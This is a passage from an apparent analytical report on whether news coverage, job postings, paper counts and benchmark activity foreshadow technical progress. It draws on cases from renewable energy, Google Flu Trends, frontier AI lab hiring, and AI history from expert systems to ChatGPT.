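The clearest claim that news can be a leading indicator comes from renewable energy. In *Bibliometrics-based foresight on renewable energy production*, Paananen and Mäkinen (2013) compared news coverage of wind and solar power in Germany and the UK with the energy each source produced. They modelled each year's production using news counts from earlier years and found that production followed coverage with a consistent delay.

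Energy production measures adoption, since a country can double its wind power by building twice as many identical turbines. The finding therefore does not show that news coverage came before any technical advance, such as a cheaper solar panel or a more efficient turbine.

One would expect coverage to come first even if the press had no foresight. Newspapers report subsidies, planning disputes and proposed wind farms, which generate electricity only after construction that can take years. The lead may be real and useful to an electricity company, but a list of planning applications would probably be a better guide.

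In *Media coverage as a descriptor of renewable energy diffusion*, an earlier thesis at Tampere, Pelkonen (2011) compared news counts with production from 1995 to 2008 in Germany, Ireland and the UK. Coverage correlated significantly with wind power in all three countries and with solar power in Germany. Its correlation with hydroelectric power was weak everywhere. Hydroelectricity is much older, and long-running dams are rarely news. Pelkonen concludes that coverage reflects how widely people use a technology only in the early phases of its spread.

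Pelkonen used the Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of values rather than their size, so it equals 1 for any two series that both rise every year. Wind coverage and wind production were both growing, so the shared trend alone could explain much of the result.

Pelkonen also judged the solar data for Ireland and the UK unsuitable for analysis. Paananen and Mäkinen thank Pelkonen for help gathering data, and their study includes British solar power. If they relied on similar figures, their result for British solar deserves less confidence than their German results and those for wind.

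### Google Flu Trends: an attention measure that failed

Influenza, though not a technology, provides a rare test of an attention signal against a good measure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, with a delay of one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day. It was meant only to estimate current levels before the official figures came out, not to forecast future flu.

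To build Google Flu Trends, Google's engineers tested 50 million common searches against official flu data for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, checked how well the system did afterwards. For the United States as a whole, the original model accounted for 91% of the variation in the official figures during the period used to build it, but only 64% in later use. A revised model, which Google introduced in September 2009, fell from 94% to 73%.

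The peaks of three epidemics show where the errors lay. The figures are the percentage of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness.

| Epidemic | Model in use | Official peak | Google's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Swine flu, autumn 2009 | Revised | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Seasonal flu, winter 2012–13 | Revised | 6.1% | 10.6% |

The original Google Flu Trends model almost completely missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. In 2012–13, the revised model overestimated flu levels by nearly 75% and put the peak three weeks late. For the week of 13 January 2013, Google's estimate was 10.56% and the official figure was 4.52%, according to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*.

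Google concluded that heavy press coverage of the flu season had led people to search for flu in numbers its model did not account for. Several researchers had already suggested this in *When Google got flu wrong*, a February 2013 report in *Nature*. If they were right, the system was partly measuring news coverage, and many of the people searching were worried rather than ill.

Critics have pointed out that this cannot be the whole explanation. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, a period that began long before the alarm of that winter. During that time, Google also changed its search engine to suggest related searches, which could prompt someone who typed a general question about flu to look up treatments as well. Flu searches could then rise without any change in illness or public concern.

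The engineers' method of choosing search terms was another weakness. With 50 million candidates and only 1,152 data points to match, some searches were bound to fit by chance. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. A model built this way partly detects winter, which may be why it missed a pandemic that began in spring. Anyone who searches thousands of keywords for ones that rose before past advances in a technology runs the same risk.

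Google stopped publishing its Flu Trends estimates in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that the system's reputation became worse than it deserved. The CDC's first figures for any week are incomplete, and the agency revises them as late reports come in. Kandula and Shaman compared both sources with the final figures. Excluding the 2012–13 season, Google's average squared error was about two and a half times that of the CDC's first figures. In 2012–13 it was 33 times as large.

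They then corrected Google's estimates using a model that included the official figures for the previous three weeks. The corrected estimates had 44% less error overall and 80% less in 2012–13, and were more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts of flu up to four weeks ahead in most regions. Search data were useful as a supplement, as long as someone kept checking them against reports from doctors.

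That correction was possible because the official figures came out every week and measured the same thing each time. AI progress has no such series, so an analyst who tracked it with news counts might not notice for years that the counts no longer reflected it.

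## What do job postings reveal, and when?

Job postings should be better evidence than headlines of what organizations plan to do, because an employer who advertises a job expects to pay a salary, which costs more than publishing an article. But most employers hire people to use technologies that already work, so postings may lag technical progress.

### From advertisement to data

Most research on US postings relies on a database compiled by Burning Glass Technologies, now part of Lightcast. The company's software collects advertisements from over 40,000 online job boards and from employers' websites, removes duplicates, and labels each one with an occupation, a location and the skills it asks for. Researchers can find postings related to a technology by using the skill labels or by searching the full text for its name.

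Searching postings for the name of a technology overcounts the jobs that involve it, because employers also describe themselves in their postings. An AI company's posting for a receptionist may mention machine learning. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, had people read 1,000 postings that mentioned a new technology. In 16% of them, the technology described the company, not the job. When the researchers ignored the first and last 50 words of each posting, where employers usually describe themselves, the figure fell to 4%.

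Better searching can't fix every problem with job postings. A company may never fill an advertised role, or may hire ten people from one advertisement. It may also advertise the same role several times in slightly different words, which makes duplicates hard to remove. Postings miss companies that train their existing staff to use AI instead of hiring. They probably also miss much of the competition for the most sought-after AI researchers, whom companies can approach directly. Fortune (2026), citing Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks where engineers move, describes elite researchers switching quickly between rival laboratories, with OpenAI and Anthropic gaining and Google DeepMind losing. A count of advertisements might not have shown this.

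### How slowly hiring follows invention

Kalyani and colleagues wanted to follow many technologies from their first patents to ordinary jobs without choosing the technologies by hand. They collected every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in a patent, from about three million US patents filed between 1976 and 2014, then narrowed the list.

| Filter | Phrases left |
|---|---|
| Appears at least twice in a patent | 17 million |
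| Absent from a large sample of American English before 1970 | 1.5 million |
| Appears in patents with many citations | 36,563 |
| Has a Wikipedia page laid out like a page about a technology | 4,277 |
| Had a period of rapid growth in patenting after 1976 | 1,899 |

The last group covers 1,286 technologies, because several phrases can name the same technology. The Wikipedia filter matched the judgments of trained human readers only 73% of the time, but the main results changed little when the researchers removed its mistakes by hand.

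They dated each technology's emergence to the first year in which its citation-weighted patent count reached 100 and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. By this measure, the mobile phone emerged in 1985 and machine learning in 1994. These dates describe patenting, so they may not match the years when the technologies improved most.

The researchers then searched about 200 million job postings, nearly all from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. They also searched 321,373 earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss quarterly results with investors. The technologies mentioned in the most calls tended to appear in the most postings, and one count accounts for 57% of the variation in the other. Just 276 technologies, each mentioned in more than 100 calls, account for about 77% of the postings.

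Earnings calls are therefore a reasonable guide to which technologies matter commercially. Kalyani and colleagues did not test whether executives mention a technology before their companies hire for it, so their study does not show that calls give early warning. Only listed companies hold these calls, so the calls don't cover private AI developers.

Hiring for a new technology starts in the cities where it was invented, often at the same companies, and then spreads. One study measured this spread by calculating how unevenly each technology's postings were distributed across 917 US urban areas, allowing for the size of each local job market. Across technologies of different ages, the unevenness fell by about 1.2% a year, and at that rate would take 82 years to reach zero. Within the same technologies over time, it fell by about 1.9% a year, which would take 54 years.

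Both figures are projections from ten years of postings. They also use a very demanding standard, since a technology can provide millions of jobs long before those jobs are spread evenly across the country. Earlier research cited in *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) suggests a shorter delay. It found that patents have their largest effects on the labour market five to twenty years after filing.

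The method selects technologies partly by how often later patents cited them, so it leaves out most of those that failed. It can show how long hiring took to follow successful inventions, but not how often an early burst of hiring was for a technology that later failed.

Jobs that involve using a technology spread more than twice as fast as jobs that involve researching, developing or producing it. The development jobs are more interesting for early warning, because the people in them may improve the technology. To separate the two kinds, the researchers looked for phrases such as "to design" close to the technology's name. When people checked the results, this method had sorted only 63% of the development postings and 68% of the use postings correctly. With about a third of postings in the wrong group, a small rise in development hiring would be easy to miss.

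### Machine learning among its rivals

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, asked whether postings could identify an important technology while it was still emerging. A general purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The researchers took 21 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's hype cycle charts and also had a skill label in the Burning Glass data. They then ranked them on four measures:

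- how evenly postings were spread across industries
- the number of postings for research jobs
- the share of the technology's postings that were for research jobs
- how evenly those research postings were spread across industries

In 2019 machine learning had the most research job postings of the 21 technologies, and they were spread across the widest range of industries. Of the four technologies with the most job postings, it was the only one in which research jobs made up more than 10%. Other writers had also proposed blockchain, 3D printing and nanotechnology as general purpose technologies, but these looked much less likely to qualify.

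The same exercise in 2010 would not have picked out machine learning, because few industries were hiring for it. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that deep learning's commercial potential became clear in 2012, when it won an image-recognition contest. Wide hiring came later, so a forecaster who relied on postings would have recognized machine learning only several years after its best-known advance. Kalyani and colleagues date the patents' takeoff to 1994, about 25 years before the 2019 ranking.

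Goldfarb and colleagues also found that postings can lead patents, another attention signal. Their measures helped predict how many patents a technology would receive five years later, even after they accounted for earlier patents. That lead is over patent grants, which come about three years after application on average, so the lead over the applications themselves may be closer to two years. The sample is small, about 20 technologies over five years, and Taska worked for the company that supplied the postings. The number of patents in a technology is also a poor guide to how quickly it improves, so the result doesn't show that postings predict faster progress.

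Across the whole economy, job postings usually lag technical progress and track adoption. An investor could reasonably use them to judge which industries are taking up machine learning.

### Hiring at the frontier

The few companies that build frontier models may be an exception, because they hire people to make things that do not exist yet. They also list their job openings publicly but keep most of their research plans private.

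In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026 to draw inferences about new products.

| Developer | Open roles | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 on a consumer device | A portable device with a camera that runs AI models itself |
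| OpenAI | 7 on robotics | Large-scale training of robots in simulation, with production growing |
| Google DeepMind | 9 on robotics | A humanoid robot with dexterous hands |
| Google DeepMind | 2 on smart glasses | Glasses that people control largely by voice |

Postings like these can reveal details that a company has not announced, such as the camera in OpenAI's device. They are less useful for discovering that a project exists. OpenAI's interest in devices was already public because it had said in May 2025 that it was buying a hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. It also had 21 open roles for work on its own chips, but it had already announced a chip partnership with Broadcom in October 2025.

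There seems to be no published count of how often such inferences turn out to be right, and Denain and Hutcheson do not score theirs against later products. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article that treats postings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as statements of priorities, concedes that most armchair theories about strategy are wrong. A fair test would record every inference, including the dull ones, on the day it was made and check it a year or two later.

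The closest thing to a check on job postings comes from China. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined six companies in June 2026. Most commercial roles at Z.ai involved selling to other businesses, while most at MiniMax involved marketing. This matches the companies' accounts for 2025, when Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer apps. MiniMax also advertised jobs far more widely abroad, and it earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai.

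These matches suggest that postings describe a company's business accurately. They do not show that postings predict anything, because the revenue came first. In one posting, Z.ai promoted an image model that it had already trained entirely on Chinese chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, asked for experience with both Nvidia's software and Chinese chips, which shows that it was working with both, but not how much it used each.

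Job postings for work on the inputs to training are the most likely to lead capability. DeepSeek advertised for someone to help run a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot sought staff to obtain both rented and self-built computing capacity. Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic practice settings where models learn to carry out long tasks. If these projects succeed, better models should follow, but the postings don't show when they will arrive or how much better they will be.

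Anthropic and OpenAI have also shifted their job postings towards sales. Over the year to March 2026, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, and they are now the largest category at both companies. Many of these jobs involve helping customers use AI, which Denain and Hutcheson take as a sign that customers are struggling to do so. Research made up only 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Total postings at these two companies therefore reflect sales more than research, and research may not be slowing even if its share of postings falls.

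Missing postings are weak evidence too, since a company may do the work without advertising for it. xAI had 27 open roles for people who prepare training data by hand. The other three developers had none, but they also depend on such work and tend to outsource it or hire less visibly. Once companies know that outsiders read their careers pages, they can also word advertisements vaguely or recruit privately.

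### When better AI means fewer advertisements

Progress in most earlier technologies eventually led to more job postings, because employers needed people who could use the new tools. AI may be different, since it can do some of the work that employers would otherwise hire for. If so, an advance in AI could raise the number of postings that ask for AI skills while lowering the total number of postings.

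The usual measure, the share of postings that mention AI, mixes these two effects. Suppose employers publish 100,000 postings and 2,600 of them ask for AI skills, the 2.6% share that Stanford HAI reports for the United States in 2025. If AI then leads employers to cut all other postings by a fifth, the share rises to about 3.2%, even though the number of AI postings hasn't changed. An analyst should look at that number as well as the share.

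*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates much faster growth, with demand for AI fluency up elevenfold since 2022. Because demand started so low, it can grow that much while most employers still do not ask for the skill. The number of postings that ask for AI skills could eventually fall if AI becomes so ordinary that employers stop mentioning it, as most no longer mention email.

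Evidence that AI is reducing hiring is suggestive but mixed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The two organizations estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The organizations attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

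The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom during the pandemic may also have contributed. The timing partly supports these other explanations, because April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, and few companies could have reorganized their work around AI by then. It is more plausible that AI has added to the gap since.

Entry-level postings give slightly stronger evidence. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. A general slowdown is therefore a less likely explanation, but the industries that use the most AI may also be those that hired too many people during the pandemic.

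Studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that among new graduates whose degrees lead to the work most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the asset manager Apollo, finds no detectable effect on employment in the most exposed occupations up to 2025, although real wages there grew more slowly. These findings could both be right, because new graduates are a small part of the workforce, and employers can hire far fewer of them for some time before the total number of workers in an occupation changes noticeably. If so, job postings may show the effect of AI earlier than employment figures do.

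A fall in postings would still usually lag capability, because employers would see what a model can do before deciding to hire fewer people. The exception would be employers who post fewer jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon, and they might be wrong.

The reversal matters most at AI developers. If their models take over more of the research, the companies could post fewer research jobs just as progress speeds up. Anyone counting the postings might then conclude that they were losing interest, much as a count of fission papers in 1942 would have suggested that physicists had moved on.

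## Did attention foreshadow AI's advances up to 2022?

Most data on job postings start around 2010, too late for much of AI's history. Papers and newspapers go back further and cover four episodes in which AI, or people's expectations of it, changed sharply: expert systems in the 1980s, neural networks from 1986 to 2012, game-playing programs up to 2016, and language models from 2017 to 2022. Individual papers sometimes described a method years before it succeeded, but the volume of papers or press coverage did not usefully predict when that success would come.

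### Thirty years of AI in the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected the more than three million articles the New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to rate how closely each related to AI. They calculated the share of each year's articles that discussed AI.

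AI's share of press coverage fell from 1987, was lowest in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009. By dates alone, the press led the deep learning boom by about three years. A neural network's victory in an image-recognition contest set off that boom in October 2012.

That lead is probably accidental. Fast and Horvitz say the cause of the rise is unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks in language and perception research and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Between 2010 and 2015, the topics most closely tied to AI in the newspaper included driverless vehicles, start-ups, cloud computing and "doomsday". Google revealed its self-driving cars in 2010, and IBM's Watson beat champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Neither relied much on deep learning at the time, so much of the coverage reflected other advances. The topics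 also included computer vision, so a few articles may have reflected real early progress.

The tone of the coverage would not have helped a forecaster much either. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, through both the slump and the recovery.

These figures cover one newspaper and depend on journalists using the label, so some of the slump may reflect the label going out of fashion.

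### Expert systems: the press left before the users did

An expert system imitates a specialist by applying if-then rules, such as "if the battery is dead, the car will not start." *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences* (Durkin, 1990) cites several systems from the 1970s, including MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics (1976), and PROSPECTOR, which helped geologists look for minerals (1977). In a blind test published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

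Press attention came later. Fast and Horvitz found only 40 New York Times abstracts that mentioned AI between 1956 and 1986, the first from 1977. Interest picked up in the early 1980s. Clifford, Jarke and Vassiliou wrote in *A Short Introduction to Expert Systems* (1983) that AI researchers generally expected a great increase in successful applications during the decade. At about the same time, the US Department of Defense began a five-year, $500 million AI programme.

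Expert system applications took longer to arrive than people had hoped. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrasted the "unrealistic expectations" around the technology with the results of projects. In a survey of British users for a government research programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins described one group with only two to five working applications each, mostly built by tiny teams with modest goals. Some famous names in the field had not delivered any working applications.

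From 1987, press coverage and business use moved in opposite directions. The New York Times wrote less about AI each year, and the share of its AI articles complaining of slow progress peaked in 1988. But by 1987 more than two-thirds of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, had expert systems under development, according to research that Durkin (1996) cites in *Expert systems*. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* records 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers it draws on date from 1986 or later. Durkin called reports of the technology's decline greatly exaggerated and cited survey results showing impressive growth.

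So coverage of expert systems lagged the capability, which existed by the late 1970s, but led widespread business use by several years. The collapse in coverage was misleading about use, but it was a better guide to the limits of the approach. Critics in 1988 complained that AI could not recognize objects or reason like a person, and rule-based programs never learned to do this well. Attention to the term "expert system" also never recovered as the hype cycle predicts.

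According to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, AI had no shared standard for comparing approaches before 1987. Nobody can therefore say how quickly expert systems improved during the boom, and the number of systems in use measures only adoption.

### Neural networks: papers two decades early

A neural network learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularized backpropagation, the main training method. Researchers took it up quickly. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) counted 75 American papers with the keyword "neural network" in 1987. Around 1990 the mix of AI topics changed abruptly in both countries, at least partly because of neural networks.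 By about 2000 neural networks' share of American AI papers was shrinking.

Their best-known success came in 2012, in a contest that used ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Entrants trained programs on 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right category was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. In an interview for *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a computer vision researcher remembered the two rates as 17% and 27%, and said the experts in the room were stunned.

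The surge in papers therefore came about 20 years before the result, and neural networks had been losing ground in the American literature for about a decade when the result came. A forecaster who relied on paper counts would have expected the breakthrough far too early, then given up on it just before it happened. Grants would not have helped. Shi and colleagues found that they moved about three years ahead of papers on neural networks, but both were mostly falling.

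The total number of AI papers would have been even less useful. Ish and colleagues found that the number of American papers matching 64 AI keywords grew by about 11% a year from 1962 to 2018. That rate fits the whole period, including the collapse of expert systems and the breakthrough of 2012. The choice of keywords may explain some of this steadiness. The researchers took them from software and conferences of 2018 and 2019, so the list leaves out "expert system" and includes statistical methods that many other sciences use, such as logistic regression.

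Whether neural networks were unpopular depends on what they are compared with. Cardon and colleagues found that neural networks had become clearly dominant in scientific publications by the mid-1990s, judging by which publications other researchers cited. But the study compared them only with symbolic AI, the tradition that produced expert systems. Ish and colleagues compared them with many kinds of AI, including newer statistical methods that were growing quickly.

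Researchers had good reasons to turn to those newer methods. Lotfi and colleagues explain that support vector machines, a rival to neural networks, looked stronger on the standard tests of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Attention followed measured performance, as a lagging indicator would, and could not show that neural networks would improve far more once they had enough data and computing power. Cardon's interviewee recalled that, after the 2012 result, someone asked the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun whether the winning models were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and he answered that they were exactly the same. The difference was the supply of labelled images and fast graphics chips, which paper counts do not measure.

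Performance on smaller problems would have given a shorter but more reliable warning. In a 2011 contest, a neural network identified German traffic signs with 99.46% accuracy, compared with 98.84% for people. This fits Korzekwa's observation that lesser-known advances usually come before a major one.

### A paper that waited

Some papers attract little notice for years and then a great deal, which bibliometricians call delayed recognition. A well-known example in AI is the 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber that introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that can carry information across a long sequence, such as a sentence. In its first decade the paper was known mainly to a small group of specialists. By the late 2010s it was receiving thousands of citations a year.

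Citations rose as the method succeeded, not before. In 2014 researchers at Google used LSTM networks to translate about as well as established systems, and in 2016 Google moved its public translation service to a system built on them. Neural translation had a similar delay. Lotfi and colleagues point out that researchers had proposed it by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the computing power, data and training techniques were in place.

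Early citations, which worked well for Benson and Magee's patents, would therefore have been a poor guide to the LSTM paper. Citations also lagged the method's decline. They kept rising after 2017, when a newer design began to replace LSTM in the leading language systems.

A forecaster can't simply look for neglected papers instead, because most papers that nobody cites for ten years never become important. An analyst in 2005 could not have told from citation counts which ones would become important.

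### Games: steady progress, sudden headlines

Games measure capability unusually well, because a program's results against rated opponents give it a rating on the same scale as human players. Chess programs had improved fairly steadily for about three decades before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, had beaten a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988.

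The New York Times's coverage of AI was at its lowest in 1995, two years before Kasparov's defeat. Chess then became one of the topics most strongly associated with AI in the late 1990s. People following chess ratings could have predicted the defeat, but the newspaper's coverage in 1995 would have led them to conclude that AI was fading.

Go was harder to predict. Programs improved quickly after 2006, and by 2013 the best could beat strong professionals with a four-stone handicap. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the leading programs, guessed that programs would need perhaps ten more years to win without a handicap. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo's developers estimated its rating at about 3,100, compared with about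 1,900 for the strongest earlier programs.

In December 2014 two groups reported that neural networks could predict the moves of expert Go players, and the better network was right 55% of the time. A specialist who read these papers had about ten months' notice of AlphaGo's first win over a professional, but counting papers would have given no warning, because two more were not noticeable among the thousands published each year.

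The press reported DeepMind's victory over Fan Hui at Go more than three months late, because DeepMind kept it secret until a journal published the details in January 2016. General AI coverage had begun to rise six years earlier, but it was about cars, start-ups and fears about the future, not Go.

### Language models: the public arrives last

Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger transformer, in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The scores below come from three tests. The first measures translation quality, GLUE covers several language tasks, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

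| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Transformer | 28.4 on English–German translation, over 2 points above the previous best |
| October 2018 | BERT, Google's language model | GLUE record rises from 72.8 to 80.5 |
| June 2019 | Successors to BERT | GLUE record passes the human score of 87.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% on MMLU |
| October 2022 | Google's Flan-PaLM | 75.2% on MMLU |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | About 70% on MMLU |

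ChatGPT scored no higher on MMLU than existing models, and most of the improvement since GPT-3 had come before ChatGPT's release. But for the first time, anyone could use such a model free of charge and without technical skill. Until late 2021 people had to join a waiting list to use GPT-3, and few people outside the field had heard of the transformer. ChatGPT drew far more press than either, so anyone judging by headlines would date the advance to the winter of 2022, about five years after the transformer and more than two years after GPT-3.

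Even in 2020, GPT-3 was not among the five news topics about the ethical use of AI that received the most attention, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021), though one of the five, Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru, followed a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Academics who study public opinion reacted late too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, more than half of which came out in 2023 or 2024.

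It is harder to say whether paper counts moved first. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI papers on arXiv rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020, or about 45% a year on average. This rise came before GPT-3's successors and ChatGPT, but the same growth would have been compatible with a major advance in 2017, 2020, 2025 or never. Some of it also came from more researchers posting preprints. The number of AI journal papers grew by 34.5% in 2020, up from 19.6% in 2019, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, too late to explain much of the change.

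US postings for AI jobs fell about 8% in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out, from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999. Their share of all postings also fell, for the first time in six years. The pandemic is a likely cause, so an investor who read the fall as a sign of slowing technical progress would have been misled.

### Research effort and benchmark records

The four episodes rely on a few famous results. Two studies looked more broadly at benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used an online collection of results on 3,765 benchmarks for language and computer vision, up to mid-2021. For each benchmark they traced the best score to date, then measured each new record as a share of all the improvement the benchmark ever saw:

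relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (final record − first record)

Suppose the record on a test goes from 50 to 60, 62 and then 80. The three gains are 33%, 7% and 60% of the total improvement of 30 points. Using these percentages puts tests with different scales on one chart, but calculating them requires the final record, which nobody knows until later. It also makes a small gain on a test that hardly improved look as large as a big gain on a test that improved a lot.

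Ott and colleagues had enough data to sort 1,079 performance curves by shape. Some benchmarks had more than one curve. About 43% of the curves rose continuously, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed flat before a sudden jump. They conclude that progress on benchmarks is rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts.

In computer vision, effort followed the advance. Intense work on image classification began in 2013, just after the ImageNet result. In language, effort seems to have come first. Researchers created new benchmarks much faster from 2015 to 2018, and the largest gains came mostly in 2018 and 2019. The two patterns may be connected, because researchers borrowed techniques from computer vision for language.

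Even so, activity was a poor signal just before the next big advance. In 2020, the year of GPT-3, the number of active benchmarks almost stopped growing, especially for language. Many tests had become too easy, and others had lost researchers' interest. Stanford HAI reports that systems quickly matched human performance on SuperGLUE, a test researchers had designed because GLUE had become too easy for earlier systems.

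A benchmark curve can go flat because the technology is stuck, because researchers have stopped trying, or because scores have reached the ceiling. The capability series thus depends partly on attention, since a record can only fall if someone attempts it, and this makes any lead or lag between benchmark activity and benchmark scores harder to interpret. The data are also incomplete. Ott and colleagues estimate that their source held only about a third of published record results, and half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. The scores can also be crude. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) found that papers reported only one kind of score for 77% of benchmark datasets.

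*Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) linked about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks to the researchers and institutions behind them. Groups that spanned several institutions, combined universities with companies and kept at a problem were more likely to improve on the best score. The European Commission's summary of the study, *AI research* (2021), adds that the presence of large technology companies also made success more likely. Forecasters may therefore learn more from who is working on a problem than from the number of papers about it.

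Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found that a new record becomes a "watershed" for many researchers. This suggests that effort responds to results as well as producing them. Neither study tested whether a rise in effort on a benchmark predicts its next record. The 25 benchmarks were also popular ones, so they leave out tests where effort produced no progress.

### How much can four cases prove?

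The table sets the main dates side by side.

| Episode | Papers | Press | Performance | What moved first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Nearly all papers on business systems date from 1986 or later | Up in the early 1980s, down from 1987 | MYCIN matches specialists in 1979 | Performance |
| Neural networks | Share surges around 1990, shrinks around 2000 | Lowest in 1995, up from late 2009 | ImageNet error falls from 26% to 15% in 2012 | Papers, by about 20 years |
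| Go | Two important papers in December 2014 | Surge from January 2016 | AlphaGo wins in October 2015 | Two papers, but not the total |
| Language models | arXiv AI papers up about 45% a year, 2015–2020 | Surge after November 2022 | GLUE record passes human score in 2019 | Performance before press; papers unclear |

In each case, the method was published before its most famous success, but it did not stand out in the counts. Press coverage was heaviest when the public could watch a program win or use one themselves. In three of the episodes, progress also depended heavily on computing power, which none of these signals measures.

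Press coverage clearly trailed performance in three of the four cases. If leading and lagging were equally likely, at least three of four cases would lag by chance about 31% of the time. The evidence is even weaker than this calculation implies, because the cases are not independent. Three involve neural networks, some researchers appear in more than one, and much of the press evidence comes from a single newspaper.

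The cases are also famous, so they leave out most false alarms. Three succeeded, and the fourth is well known because it was so disappointing. The set omits, for example, Japan's Fifth Generation project, which set out in 1982 to build computers that could reason, received worldwide press coverage, and ended a decade later without reaching its most ambitious goals.

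## Do papers and press still keep pace with AI since 2023?

ChatGPT's release set off a rush of papers that test language models, but most of them test models well behind the best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched OpenAlex, a free index of research publications, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mention language models. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points below the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

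### What a point on the index means

The best models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, so no single test covers the whole period. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them as follows:

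expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

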